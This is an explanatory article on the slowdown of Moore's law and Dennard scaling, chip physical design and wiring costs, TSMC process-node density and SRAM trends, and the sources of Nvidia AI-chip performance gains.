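# The slowdown of Moore's law and the search for performance through automated chip design

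## What is Moore's law, and what does a chip's layout have to do with its speed?

Moore's law is the observation, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the electrical switches that make up a computer's logic and memory. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds transistors and the metal wires connecting them. For several decades, manufacturers could make chips faster and cheaper mainly by shrinking the transistors. Shrinking now brings smaller gains, so chip companies and researchers are paying more attention to the design itself: which circuits a chip contains, where they sit on the silicon, and how the wires run between them. Software has long handled much of this work, and many newer programs use machine learning.

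### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law was originally about cost. Adding components to a piece of silicon spreads its cost over more of them, but it also lowers the share of chips that work, so at any given time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and he extended the trend to 65,000 components in 1975. He drew his line through only five data points, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's online history of the forecast.

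Ten years later the annual doubling had held. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer devices and circuits that wasted less of the surface. He thought further improvements of this kind could yield at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. People now call this slower rate Moore's law. It describes what manufacturers achieved at a price customers would pay, and no physical principle requires it.

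In the decades that followed, each new manufacturing generation, or process node, cut the linear dimensions on a chip by about 30% (James, *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*). The same circuit then took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so transistor density (transistors per square millimetre) doubled.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) explained how smaller transistors lead to faster chips in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and the voltages applied to it, by the same factor κ, and multiply the concentration of impurities added to the silicon by κ. The current and the capacitance (the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt) then both fall by a factor of κ. A circuit's switching time is proportional to voltage × capacitance / current, so it also falls by a factor of κ.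 Power is voltage × current, so it falls by a factor of κ². Since the area also falls by a factor of κ², the power per unit of area stays the same. The team built transistors with κ = 5, and the measured curves closely matched the prediction.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value of the scaling factor κ for one generation. So under Dennard's rules, each generation had twice as many gates (circuits that compute simple logical functions) in the same area, running 1.4 times as fast with no extra heat.

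This stopped working in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. Lowering the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, by 100 millivolts increases this leakage about tenfold. Dennard and colleagues had already warned that this behaviour does not scale. For years the leakage was negligible because thresholds started out around 800 millivolts. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that from the 130-nanometre node onward the supply voltage fell slowly, if at all.

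Power density rises when transistors shrink but their voltage stays fixed. The energy a gate uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Under Dennard's rules, a shrink by 1.4 cut that energy by 1.4³, or about 2.7. With a fixed voltage, the same shrink cuts it by only 1.4. The same area then holds twice as many gates, each switching 1.4 times as often with 1/1.4 of the energy, so it draws twice the power. Processor designers had no room for this increase. They had been doubling clock frequency every generation, faster than the transistors alone allowed, and Horowitz and colleagues estimate that power density had already risen 30-fold. The National Research Council puts the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per chip.

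Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because of the cooling it would have needed (Markov 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*). Clock frequency rose by about 40% a year before this "power wall" and by about 2% a year after it, according to lecture notes from Simon Fraser University with data to 2017. Transistor counts kept growing. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a Pentium 4 from 2004 with an Intel processor from roughly ten years later. The newer chip's clock is only marginally faster, but it has about 1.4 billion transistors against 125 million, and a power rating of 88 watts against 115. The added transistors went into things such as four processor cores and built-in graphics, and no longer brought an automatic increase in speed.

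### From architecture to tape-out

Designers first decide on the chip's architecture, meaning how many processing units and how much memory it has, and how data moves between them. They then write a hardware description, which resembles a computer program and specifies what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. From there they rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. In a step called synthesis, the software translates the description into a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and its nets, the groups of connection points (pins) that wires must join.

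The components are either standard cells or macros. Standard cells are small ready-made logic gates, while macros are much larger ready-made blocks, most often memory arrays, that the software places as one piece. The ten test circuits in *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) range from an elevator controller with 176 cells to a version of the AI accelerator NVDLA with 1,478,865.

Nothing in a netlist has a position. Giving it one is the job of physical design, which proceeds in stages:

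1. Floorplanning fixes the outline of the chip or block, the positions of the pins along its edge, and the regions for large blocks. Engineers or software also place the macros at this point, before the standard cells.
2. Power planning lays out the grid of wires that brings electricity to every part.
3. Standard-cell placement gives each cell a legal spot in rows, in the space the macros leave free. *Trinity* (2026), a paper on automated floorplanning, puts the number of cells at 100,000 to 10 million, compared with tens to a few hundred blocks in floorplanning.
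4. Clock tree synthesis builds the branching network that carries the clock signal to every storage element at nearly the same moment.
5. Routing draws the wires on a stack of metal layers. A coarse pass, global routing, picks a rough path for each net, and detailed routing then fixes the exact tracks.
6. In the final checks, or sign-off, software verifies that signals arrive on time and that the geometry obeys the factory's rules, for example on how close two wires may run.

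After sign-off the company releases the design for manufacture, an event the industry calls tape-out.

The stages constrain each other heavily. A badly placed macro leaves a narrow channel for cells, the cells crowd together, and several steps later the router runs out of space there. Engineers then go back and change the floorplan. Li and colleagues say that experienced engineers can anticipate, while floorplanning, where routing will jam. This skill is hard to express as an algorithm.

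### Why wires matter

A wire has resistance and capacitance, and the gate at one end has to push charge through it until the far end reaches the right voltage. Resistance and capacitance both grow in proportion to the wire's length. The wire's own delay is proportional to their product, so a wire twice as long takes about four times as long to respond.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wires* (2005) gives an example from a 0.18-micrometre process. A small gate driving a typical load right next to it takes 75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). With 1 millimetre of thin wire in between, the delay becomes 591 picoseconds. Most of the increase comes from the small gate being too weak to charge the wire quickly, which a bigger gate would improve. The wire's own resistance and capacitance add only about 26 picoseconds, but this part grows with the square of the length. By the same formula, it reaches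 about 2,600 picoseconds at 10 millimetres, and a stronger gate cannot remove it.

Designers split long wires into segments with repeaters, gates that only strengthen the signal and pass it on, so that delay grows in proportion to a wire's length rather than to the square of its length. But repeaters take up area and use power, and Markov put their share at 50–80% of all gates in the high-performance chips of 2014.

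Shrinking a chip speeds up its transistors but not its wires, as Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974. A wire that shrinks by κ in every dimension has κ times the resistance and 1/κ of the capacitance, so its response time stays the same. A wire that still has to cross the same distance gets slower. The problem is easy to overstate, since most wires are short and connect neighbours. Ho, Mai and Horowitz found in *The Future of Wires* that wires which get shorter with each node either keep pace with the gates or fall behind slowly. Still, by Markov's account, gates caused most of the delay in a circuit until 2000, and interconnect has since come to cause most of it.

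Wires also use energy. Each time a signal changes, the driving gate charges or discharges the whole wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's length. Moore wrote in 1965 that power goes mainly into driving lines. Markov estimates that wires and repeaters dissipate 30–60% of a chip's energy. In *On the Model of Computation*, a published debate with Vishkin, the computer architect William Dally gives the example of on-chip memory. Reading 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte array takes 0.64 picojoules and 0.3 nanoseconds. Reading them from a 256-megabyte memory made of such arrays, about 100 square millimetres in area, takes 58 picojoules and 12.3 nanoseconds. Moving the address and the data across the chip accounts for 57.4 of those picojoules and 12 of those nanoseconds.

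Two layouts of the same netlist can differ in speed and power. If a memory macro sits on the far side of the block from the logic that reads it, the signals for every read have to cross the block, which takes more time and energy.

### Estimates and post-route results

Engineers judge a finished layout by its power, performance and area, or PPA. Area matters largely because a smaller chip is cheaper to make. Performance depends on timing. Suppose the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds. A signal that needs 940 picoseconds to travel from one storage element to the next has a slack of +60. One that needs 1,050 has a slack of −50, so the design fails at that clock speed. If three paths fail, by 50, 20 and 10 picoseconds, the worst negative slack (WNS) is −50 and the total negative slack (TNS) is −80. WNS determines how much the clock would have to slow down for the design to work, and TNS is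 a rough guide to how much repair work is left.

Engineers also closely watch congestion, the demand for wiring space in a region relative to the tracks available there. Where demand is too high, wires take detours, which makes them longer and slower, or the router fails to finish.

During placement, however, there are no wires to measure. Placement programs therefore use a stand-in, half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). For each net the program draws the smallest box around the net's pins and adds the box's width and height. It then sums over all nets:

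$$\text{HPWL} = \sum_{\text{nets}} \left[ (x_{\max} - x_{\min}) + (y_{\max} - y_{\min}) \right]$$

A net with pins at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4) fits in a box 3 wide and 4 high, so its half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) is 3 + 4 = 7. This equals the length of the shortest possible wiring, since wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, and three branches that meet at (1,1) have lengths 2, 2 and 3. With more pins, the estimate can be too low. Four pins at the corners of a square of side 1 have an HPWL of 2, but the shortest wiring has length 3. HPWL also ignores detours around congested areas and the choice of metal layer. *R2G* (2026), a collection of circuit data for machine learning, therefore records HPWL for placed layouts and the exact wire length only for routed ones.

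HPWL is a simple example of a proxy cost, a quick-to-compute score that a program optimises in place of final PPA. In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) tested how good a stand-in it is on ten circuits. They produced 20 macro placements of each circuit by varying the settings of one placement program, ran all 200 through the full flow, and checked whether early measurements put the placements in the same order as the final WNS did. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

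| What they measured | Average rank correlation with final WNS | Average hours per placement |
|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock tree | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock tree | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (the reference) | 3.7 |

Half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) was almost useless for predicting which placement would end up fastest. This is plausible because HPWL weights all nets equally, while worst negative slack (WNS) depends on the single worst path, which doesn't improve when wires with time to spare get shorter. The timing estimate made after building the clock tree was inconsistent, with a correlation of 0.83 on one circuit and −0.31 on another. The ranking became dependable only after global routing, when the correlation was at least 0.78 on every circuit.

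The test probably understates how useful HPWL is. All 20 placements of a circuit came from the same competent program, so they were presumably all reasonable, and HPWL may still separate a reasonable layout from a terrible one. Total wire length also affects power and congestion, which this comparison leaves out. *See it to Place it* (2026), a paper on macro placement, defends wirelength, arguing that it directly targets the physical causes of final PPA. That is a fair point, but a lower HPWL is still weak evidence of a faster chip. Showing that a chip is faster requires the post-route result, which is PPA measured after the software has drawn all the wires and optimised the layout.

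The obstacle is time. For circuits of 33,000 to 427,000 cells, a search that tries 10,000 placements needs at most about four days of computing if it scores them by HPWL, 83 days if it runs each one through global routing, and more than four years if it runs each one through detailed routing. On realistic industrial designs, a single pass through the full flow can take weeks, according to *See it to Place it*.

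## How much has transistor density scaling slowed?

A new process node used to double transistor density about every two years. Recent nodes raise it by 15–30% on a typical chip and arrive two to three years apart, so density now takes nine or ten years to double. The density of logic circuits alone doubles in about six years, but on-chip memory has barely shrunk since 2020.

Most of the evidence comes from TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies). TSMC names its nodes N7, N5, N3 and N2, followed by A16, A14 and so on. A letter at the end marks a variant. For example, N3E is a cheaper revision of the first N3 process, and N2P is a slightly faster N2.

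### The published figures

TSMC gives density relative to an earlier node, using either of two ratios. Logic density covers logic circuits only. Chip density assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, according to *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* (Shilov, 2022). SRAM (static random-access memory) is fast memory on the same silicon as the logic. Analog circuits handle continuously varying signals, for example where data enters and leaves the chip. Chip density is usually the smaller number, and it is the better guide to what a whole processor gains.

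The table below combines figures from TSMC's website, Shilov's article and two Tom's Hardware articles, *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* and *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| Node and baseline | Logic density | Chip density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E vs N5 | about 1.6x | about 1.3x | +18% | −34% | late 2023 |
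| N2 vs N3E | up to 1.2x | 1.15x | +10–15% | −25–30% | late 2025 |
| A16 vs N2P | not given | 1.07–1.10x | +8–10% | −15–20% | 2027 (plan) |
| A14 vs N2 | 1.23x | 1.2x | +10–15% | −25–30% | 2028 (plan) |
| A13 vs A14 | 1.06x | not given | not given | not given | 2029 (plan) |

The speed and power columns are alternatives. A designer who moves a circuit from N3E to N2 can run it 10–15% faster at the same power, run it at the same speed on 25–30% less power, or choose a point in between.

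Any estimate of the pace depends on when each node entered volume production, and sources conflict on N5. Shilov's table lists the second quarter of 2022, while a Chinese news report, 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), gives 2020. The 2022 date is presumably a misprint, since TSMC says both N4 (an improved N5) and N3 started in 2022. The N2 date is firm because Tom's Hardware quotes TSMC's statement that volume production started in the fourth quarter of 2025.

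From N5 to N2, then, chip density rose by 1.3 × 1.15, or about 1.5x, in roughly five and a half years. At a constant rate, the time to double is

$$5.5 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.495} \approx 9.5 \text{ years.}$$

If TSMC's "about 1.3x" is rounded from anything between 1.25x and 1.35x, density is doubling every 8.7 to 10.5 years. That is far slower than Moore's pace of doubling every two years, which would have multiplied density by 6.7 over the period measured.

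Logic density rose by up to 1.92x (1.6 × 1.2), a doubling time of a little under six years, which is also slower than before. According to TSMC, N7 has three times the logic density of N16, with one node (10 nm) between them, so the average gain was about 1.7x per node.

TSMC's roadmap implies that density scaling will stay slow but not slow further. A14 would add another 1.2x in 2028, bringing the total since N5 to about 1.8x in eight years, which is again a doubling time of about 9.5 years. This total excludes the 1.07–1.10x for A16, which is N2P with the power wiring moved to the back of the silicon, because TSMC measures A14 against plain N2 and will make it without that feature at first.

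TSMC releases smaller steps between these larger ones. A13 is A14 with every length reduced by about 3%, which saves about 6% of the area (0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94). A traditional node cut lengths by 30%.

Power has improved more than density. By TSMC's figures, moving a circuit from N5 to N2 at the same speed cuts its power use to a bit less than half (0.66 × 0.70–0.75), while a mixed chip shrinks to two thirds of its area. When TSMC first described N2 in 2022, Shilov similarly wrote that the speed and power gains were in line with earlier nodes and only the density gain was disappointing.

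All of these numbers come from the seller. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, examined the conference paper in which TSMC presented N2. Jones works at TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made. He found that the paper gave no transistor or wire spacings and no memory cell size, and that its graphs showed only relative values without units. One version had a graph in which power efficiency improved by 55% from N3 to N2, although TSMC had announced 30%. The final version omitted that graph. The reported gain also depends on which density ratio is used. On its website, TSMC lists around 20% more transistor density for N2P than for N3E, but not the 15% mixed-chip figure for N2.

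### Why a whole chip gains less than its logic

The percentages in TSMC's mix are most naturally read as shares of a chip's area on the older node. Suppose logic becomes denser by a factor L, SRAM by S and analog circuits by A. The whole chip then becomes denser by

$$\frac{1}{0.5/L + 0.3/S + 0.2/A}.$$

For N3E over N5, L is about 1.6. If SRAM and analog circuits don't shrink, the formula gives 1.23. TSMC's figure is 1.3, so those circuits may have shrunk slightly, or rounding may account for some of the gap. For N2 over N3E, L is at most 1.2 and TSMC's figure for SRAM is 1.1. If analog circuits don't shrink, the formula gives 1.12, while TSMC's published figure is 1.15.

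By this formula, shrinking logic alone could at most double density, because the other half of the chip would stay the same size. Real chips also differ from the assumed mix. By the same calculation, if only logic shrank from N5 to N3E, density would rise about 1.36x for a chip with 70% logic and only 1.13x for one with 30% logic.

### SRAM

An SRAM bitcell usually has six transistors and stores one bit. The densest cell measured 0.027 square micrometres (µm²) at N7 and 0.021 at N5. Shrinking then nearly stopped, as the first N3 process had a cell of 0.0199 µm² and N3E went back to 0.021, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*.

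James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, attributes the slowdown partly to the limits of FinFETs, the transistors TSMC used up to N3. A FinFET's channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Engineers had raised the current by making the fins taller, but they had reached the limit. They could not shorten the gates further without losing control of the channel, and they had already cut the number of fins per transistor to one. N3E also dropped some of the most expensive manufacturing steps, which reduced density. TSMC recovered some of the lost density in logic through design-technology co-optimisation, adjusting the circuit layouts and the manufacturing process together, but this did not help the SRAM cell.

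N2 replaced FinFETs with nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. TSMC gives the N2 SRAM cell as 0.021 µm², the same as at N5, in a 2025 paper summarised on *Memory*, a TSMC web page on its research. Before N2's launch, Tom's Hardware reported that the cell would shrink to about 0.0175 µm² and attributed the number to TSMC's upcoming conference paper. But, as Jones noted, the conference paper doesn't include a cell size.

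The wrong number probably came from assuming that the cell shrank in proportion to the whole array. Tom's Hardware lists an array density of 31.8 megabits per square millimetre (Mb/mm²) for N3E and 38 for N2, which would give a cell size of 0.021 × 31.8/38 = 0.0176. But an array also contains circuits that select a row and amplify the faint signal from each cell, and N2 got denser by shrinking these circuits.

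By Jones's method, 25.0 million cells of 0.027 µm² fill 0.675 mm² of each square millimetre at N7, leaving about a third as overhead. At N2, 38.1 million cells of 0.021 µm² fill 0.80 mm², leaving a fifth. The arrays became 1.52x as dense between the two nodes, with a factor of 1.29 from the smaller cell and 1.19 from the lower overhead.

TSMC credits the 1.1x gain over its previous node to design-technology co-optimisation. The gain would be 1.2x over the N3E figure from Tom's Hardware, so TSMC presumably compared against a denser N3 array. Intel claims about the same density, 38 Mb/mm², for its competing 18A process.

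Designers can't continue this for long, because even with no overhead, cells of 0.021 µm² fit at most 47.6 million bits into a square millimetre. IT之家's report on a TSMC event in Munich, *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), gives TSMC's target for A14 as 48 Mb/mm². A14 therefore needs a smaller cell, which TSMC says it has. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) gives its area as under 0.017 µm² and describes it as the smallest in the world.

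Cells of that size would fill about 82% of the array, nearly the same share as at N2, so most of the gain would come from the cell itself. TSMC puts the gain at 1.28x over N2P, which is consistent with a baseline close to the 37.42 Mb/mm² of an N2 memory described in *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (VLSI Symposium, 2026), a conference preview.

On A14, unlike on N3E and N2, SRAM would improve at least as much as logic. With L = 1.23, S = 1.28 and no gain in analog circuits, the mixed-chip formula gives 1.19, close to TSMC's 1.2. SRAM scaling would recover, but from a very low rate. An SRAM cell that shrinks from 0.021 µm² in 2020 to 0.017 µm² in 2028 would take about 26 years to halve in area at that pace.

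Modern processors devote a lot of area to SRAM, since fetching data from a separate memory chip takes far longer and uses more energy. When cells don't shrink, a larger cache takes up more chip area. Whether A14's smaller cell leads to bigger caches or smaller chips depends on the designs, yield and price, as 快科技 points out.

### Intel and Samsung

The slowdown also appears to affect TSMC's two main rivals, Intel and Samsung. Jones compared the density of logic transistors in the three companies' 2-nanometre-class processes and ranked TSMC's N2 well ahead, followed by Intel's 18A and then Samsung's process. He had to estimate the spacings for Intel's process himself, so the ranking is more reliable than any exact ratio. By his analysis, 18A is the fastest of the three.

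Intel's next step, 18A-P, improves speed and power instead of density. Intel reports 9% more speed at the same power, or over 18% better energy efficiency at the same speed, on a part of an Arm processor core. Chips designed for 18A can move to 18A-P without a redesign. Samsung aims to introduce its 1.4-nanometre process in 2029, a year after TSMC's A14, according to 권 (2026), *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*.

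### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

Moore's original forecast was about cost, so cost is arguably a better test of his law than density, but foundries don't publish their prices. Chipmakers pay by the wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many chips, so the cost per transistor is roughly the wafer price divided by the number of working transistors on the wafer.

Jones disputes widespread press reports that TSMC would charge $30,000 for an N2 wafer. Before N3 entered production, TechInsights estimated that an N3 wafer would cost less than $20,000, while some customers insisted the price would be $20,000 to $25,000. TechInsights later calculated from TSMC's financial reports that the volume price was thousands of dollars below $20,000. It expects the $30,000 figure for N2 to be too high as well, at least for high-volume customers.

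Jones also argues that the price would make little sense. Going from under $20,000 to $30,000 means paying more than 1.5x as much for 1.15x the density, which raises the cost of each transistor by at least 30%. He expects it to push customers towards Intel and Samsung.

His first argument is stronger, because it rests on a similar rumour that turned out to be wrong. The second assumes that customers pay for density, but they also pay for lower power. According to Tom's Hardware, cost matters less than performance to makers of AI chips. Some of them might well accept a higher price per transistor.

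TechInsights' lower estimate doesn't imply that transistors are getting cheaper, either. With 1.15x the density, the cost per transistor rises if the wafer price increases by more than 15%. If an N3 wafer cost $18,000, for example, an N2 wafer could cost up to $20,700 without raising the cost per transistor. At $25,000, well under the disputed figure, each transistor would cost about 21% more.

IT之家's more recent report on the Munich event mentions that wafer prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027, which would offset A14's whole density gain. These calculations assume equal yields, but a new process usually has more defects at first. TSMC reported a yield of about 90% for a 256-megabit SRAM test chip while N2 was still in trial production, in a paper summarised in TSMC's *Logic*. That yield is good, but a large processor has more area in which a defect can fall.

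### Is Moore's law dead?

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, has long said that Moore's law is dead. In the VLSI Symposium's *2024 VLSI Program* (2024), Liwei Wang of AMD makes the milder claim that new nodes are arriving more slowly and bringing less benefit.

Manufacturers dispute that Moore's law is "dead". Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, called A14 a "very, very substantial technology", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025). Its 1.2x density gain is far smaller than the old doubling, but A14 is a full redesign with a new generation of transistors, and TSMC expects it to improve logic, SRAM, speed and power all at once.

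The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Moore's law has ended if it means doubling density every two years. It has probably also ended if it means that transistors get cheaper with each new generation, though the evidence is weaker because the prices are secret. It continues if it means fitting more transistors into one product, but not mainly through smaller transistors.

This last version is closer to Moore's own than it may seem, since part of the early growth he described came from larger chips. A chip can't grow much beyond the reticle limit, the area that a lithography machine exposes in one shot. TSMC gets around this by mounting many chips side by side in one package. TSMC (2026) announced that it already makes packages of 5.5 times the reticle area and plans one of 14 times in 2028, with about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. That would be 2.5x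 the silicon in about two years, faster than Moore's law. But every chip in the package still has to be made at full price, so a package with 2.5x the silicon costs more and uses more power.

Manufacturers can also stack chips. TSMC plans to stack one A14 chip on another from 2029, with 1.8x as many connections per unit of area as in its N2 stacks. Stacking two chips doubles the number of transistors above the same area of circuit board and shortens some of the wires between them. The heat from both chips has to leave through the same area, which limits how much power they can use.

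Backside power delivery is a more modest change. The wires that bring power to the transistors have always taken up space on the front of the chip that signal wires could use. TSMC's A16 process moves them to the back, which increases density by 7–10% without shrinking the transistors. The benefit is greatest for large chips that use a lot of power. Jones hears that makers of mobile chips don't want the feature because of its cost, and TSMC is leaving it out of the first version of A14.

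Stacking transistors inside the logic cell may bring a larger gain. Logic gates need both n-type and p-type transistors, which now sit side by side. A complementary FET, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, Samsung presented stacked transistors with gates spaced 42 nanometres apart, and Intel presented working inverters, the simplest logic gate, at 45 nanometres. These are laboratory results, and TSMC's roadmap to 2029 contains only nanosheet nodes.

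The roadmap has slipped, though less than reports of a delay might suggest. TSMC had planned A16 for the second half of 2026, but in April 2026 it moved it to 2027. Zhang said the process would be ready in 2026 but the customers' products would not. In November, at the Munich event, TSMC said it expected mass production to start around the end of the year, with the first chips about a year later. Outsiders can't easily check whether the process or the customers' products caused the delay.

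TSMC has otherwise kept to its dates. In 2022 it promised N2 for the second half of 2025 with more than 1.1x the chip density of N3E, and it delivered N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025 with 1.15x the density. TSMC (2025) scheduled A14 for 2028, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, repeated that date in July 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028*, 2026). By November the A14 design kit had reached version 0.9, which generally means that customers can begin designing chips (Shilov, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, 2026).

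Intel missed a node milestone in 2015 and was still struggling to recover eleven years and four chief executives later, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®–Apple, Nvidia, and TSMC*. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the industry's joint forecast, once projected a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 8 nanometres for 2028 and now projects it for 2033. Its editors suggest that better packaging and design-technology co-optimisation have made finer lines less urgent. That may be true, but it would also be a convenient explanation if finer lines were simply too hard or too expensive.

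Manufacturers can still turn to high-NA lithography machines, which are expensive but can print finer patterns than the current ones. Intel plans to use them for its 14A process from 2027 or 2028, while TSMC plans to do without them through 2029. Zhang said that TSMC might have to adopt them one day, but that for now its engineers still find ways to shrink transistors with the machines they have.

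## Where have recent gains in chip performance come from?

The speed of AI chips has grown much faster than transistor density. Density on a typical TSMC chip now takes nine or ten years to double. By Nvidia's count, the peak speed of its AI chips has doubled about once a year since 2012. Most of that increase came from architecture. Newer chips use less precise numbers, do more arithmetic per instruction and skip some multiplications by zero.

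These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built for drawing images. They perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. This suits neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, because most of their running time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Some of these matrices hold the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

### Huang's law and Dally's breakdown

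People call the trend Huang's law, after Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to Merritt's article *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog, the magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column popularised it. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, expresses the trend as a doubling every 1.08 years.

The best-known account of the causes comes from William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, charted the peak speed of single Nvidia chips at inference, which means running a network that has finished training. The K20X of 2012 managed 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 4,000 trillion, a rise of about 1,000x in ten years. A year later, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, added the B200 at 20,000 trillion, which makes about 5,000x in twelve years. He attributed the gains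 as follows:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16x | 32x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Die size | none | 2x |
| Product | 1,000x | 4,800x |

The K20X stored each number in 32 bits because graphics needed that precision. Neural networks need much less, so later chips added 16-bit, 8-bit and finally 4-bit formats. In long multiplication, every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, so the energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Mark Horowitz's measurements for a 45-nanometre process, included in Dally's slides, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, a ratio of 15.5, close to the expected 16. The multiplier also shrinks from 3,495 to 282 square micrometres, so more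 multipliers fit on a chip. The last step, from 8 bits to 4, only doubled the B200's rated speed.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a talk at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026) explained how Nvidia makes 4 bits enough. Most weights lie near zero, with a few outliers. Capping the outliers at a maximum lets the 16 values sit closer together where most of the weights are, which makes 4 bits nearly as accurate as 6. The chip also applies a separate scale to each group of 16 numbers, which adds half a bit per number.

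Complex instructions save a different kind of energy. Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the input numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on a 45-nanometre process, whereas one 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5. So at first about 95% of the energy went on overhead. Nvidia then introduced instructions that do more work each:

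| Instruction | Operations | Energy for the arithmetic | Energy per operation, with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiplications, summed | 8 | 6 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Multiplying two 4×4 matrices | 128 | 110 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

The energy per operation falls about 14-fold from the first row to the last, which fits Dally's 12.5x. Nvidia markets the circuits that carry out the matrix instructions as "tensor cores".

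Sparsity takes advantage of the many weights in a neural network that are close to zero. Engineers set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, then retrain the network so that the others compensate. The chip stores only the non-zero weights and their positions, and does only half the multiplications. Its rated speed also counts the multiplications it skipped.

For the process factor, Dally used performance per watt. Nvidia went from a 28-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one. The names suggest a sevenfold improvement, but he found only 3x, and he notes that the spacing of the metal wires also shrank by a little less than 3x. Dally said Nvidia "kind of cheated" on the die-size factor, which comes from selling two chips, both at the reticle limit, as one B200 GPU.

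### Testing the breakdown

These are a vendor's figures for its own products, and the total counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. Epoch AI's comparisons avoid this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits. Doing the same for Dally's chart cuts the 5,000x to about 630x. Leaving out sparsity, which helps only if the network has enough zeros, halves this to about 320x, and counting per die halves it again to about 160x. That still means performance doubled about every 20 months, faster than Moore's law.

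Weighting by bits can understate the gain, because if a network gives equally good answers at 4 bits, its user gets the whole speed-up. But Epoch AI notes that training often needs higher precision than inference, so the 5,000x figure applies to inference at best.

The contribution of each factor is less certain than the total gain, and Epoch AI's data are consistent with a quite different split. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 is about 17 times as fast as the K20X, at 67 trillion operations per second against 3.9 trillion in Epoch AI's chip database. Using 8-bit numbers on its tensor cores makes the H100 another 30 times faster, and sparsity doubles that, so the total is again about 1,000x. In this split, number formats and complex instructions together account for 30x, while Dally attributes 200x to them.

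Dally's split is based on how much energy each change saved, while the other split compares the H100 with itself in different modes. Neither isolates the effect of manufacturing, because Nvidia decides how much silicon to devote to each kind of arithmetic. The B200 is slightly slower than the H100 at 32-bit arithmetic despite having two dies, so the extra silicon evidently went elsewhere. Still, Dally's 2.5x for process probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because the H100 would not have had room for so many tensor cores without denser transistors.

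Some of the speed also came from using more power, which the table does not include. Dally reports that efficiency (speed per watt) rose 1,250x over the twelve years in which speed rose 5,000x, so a B200 must draw about four times as much power as a K20X. The B200 has two dies, so each draws about twice as much power as the K20X's single die.

Peak speed is also only an upper limit. Training typically uses between 20% and 70% of it, according to Epoch AI. On MLPerf, an independent set of benchmarks, the H100 trained networks up to 6.7x as fast as the previous chip, the A100, had two and a half years earlier, according to Dally's slides. But better software alone had by then made the A100 up to 2.5x faster. If both maxima come from the same test, the new hardware made training roughly 2.7x faster, compared with a 3.2x increase in peak speed.

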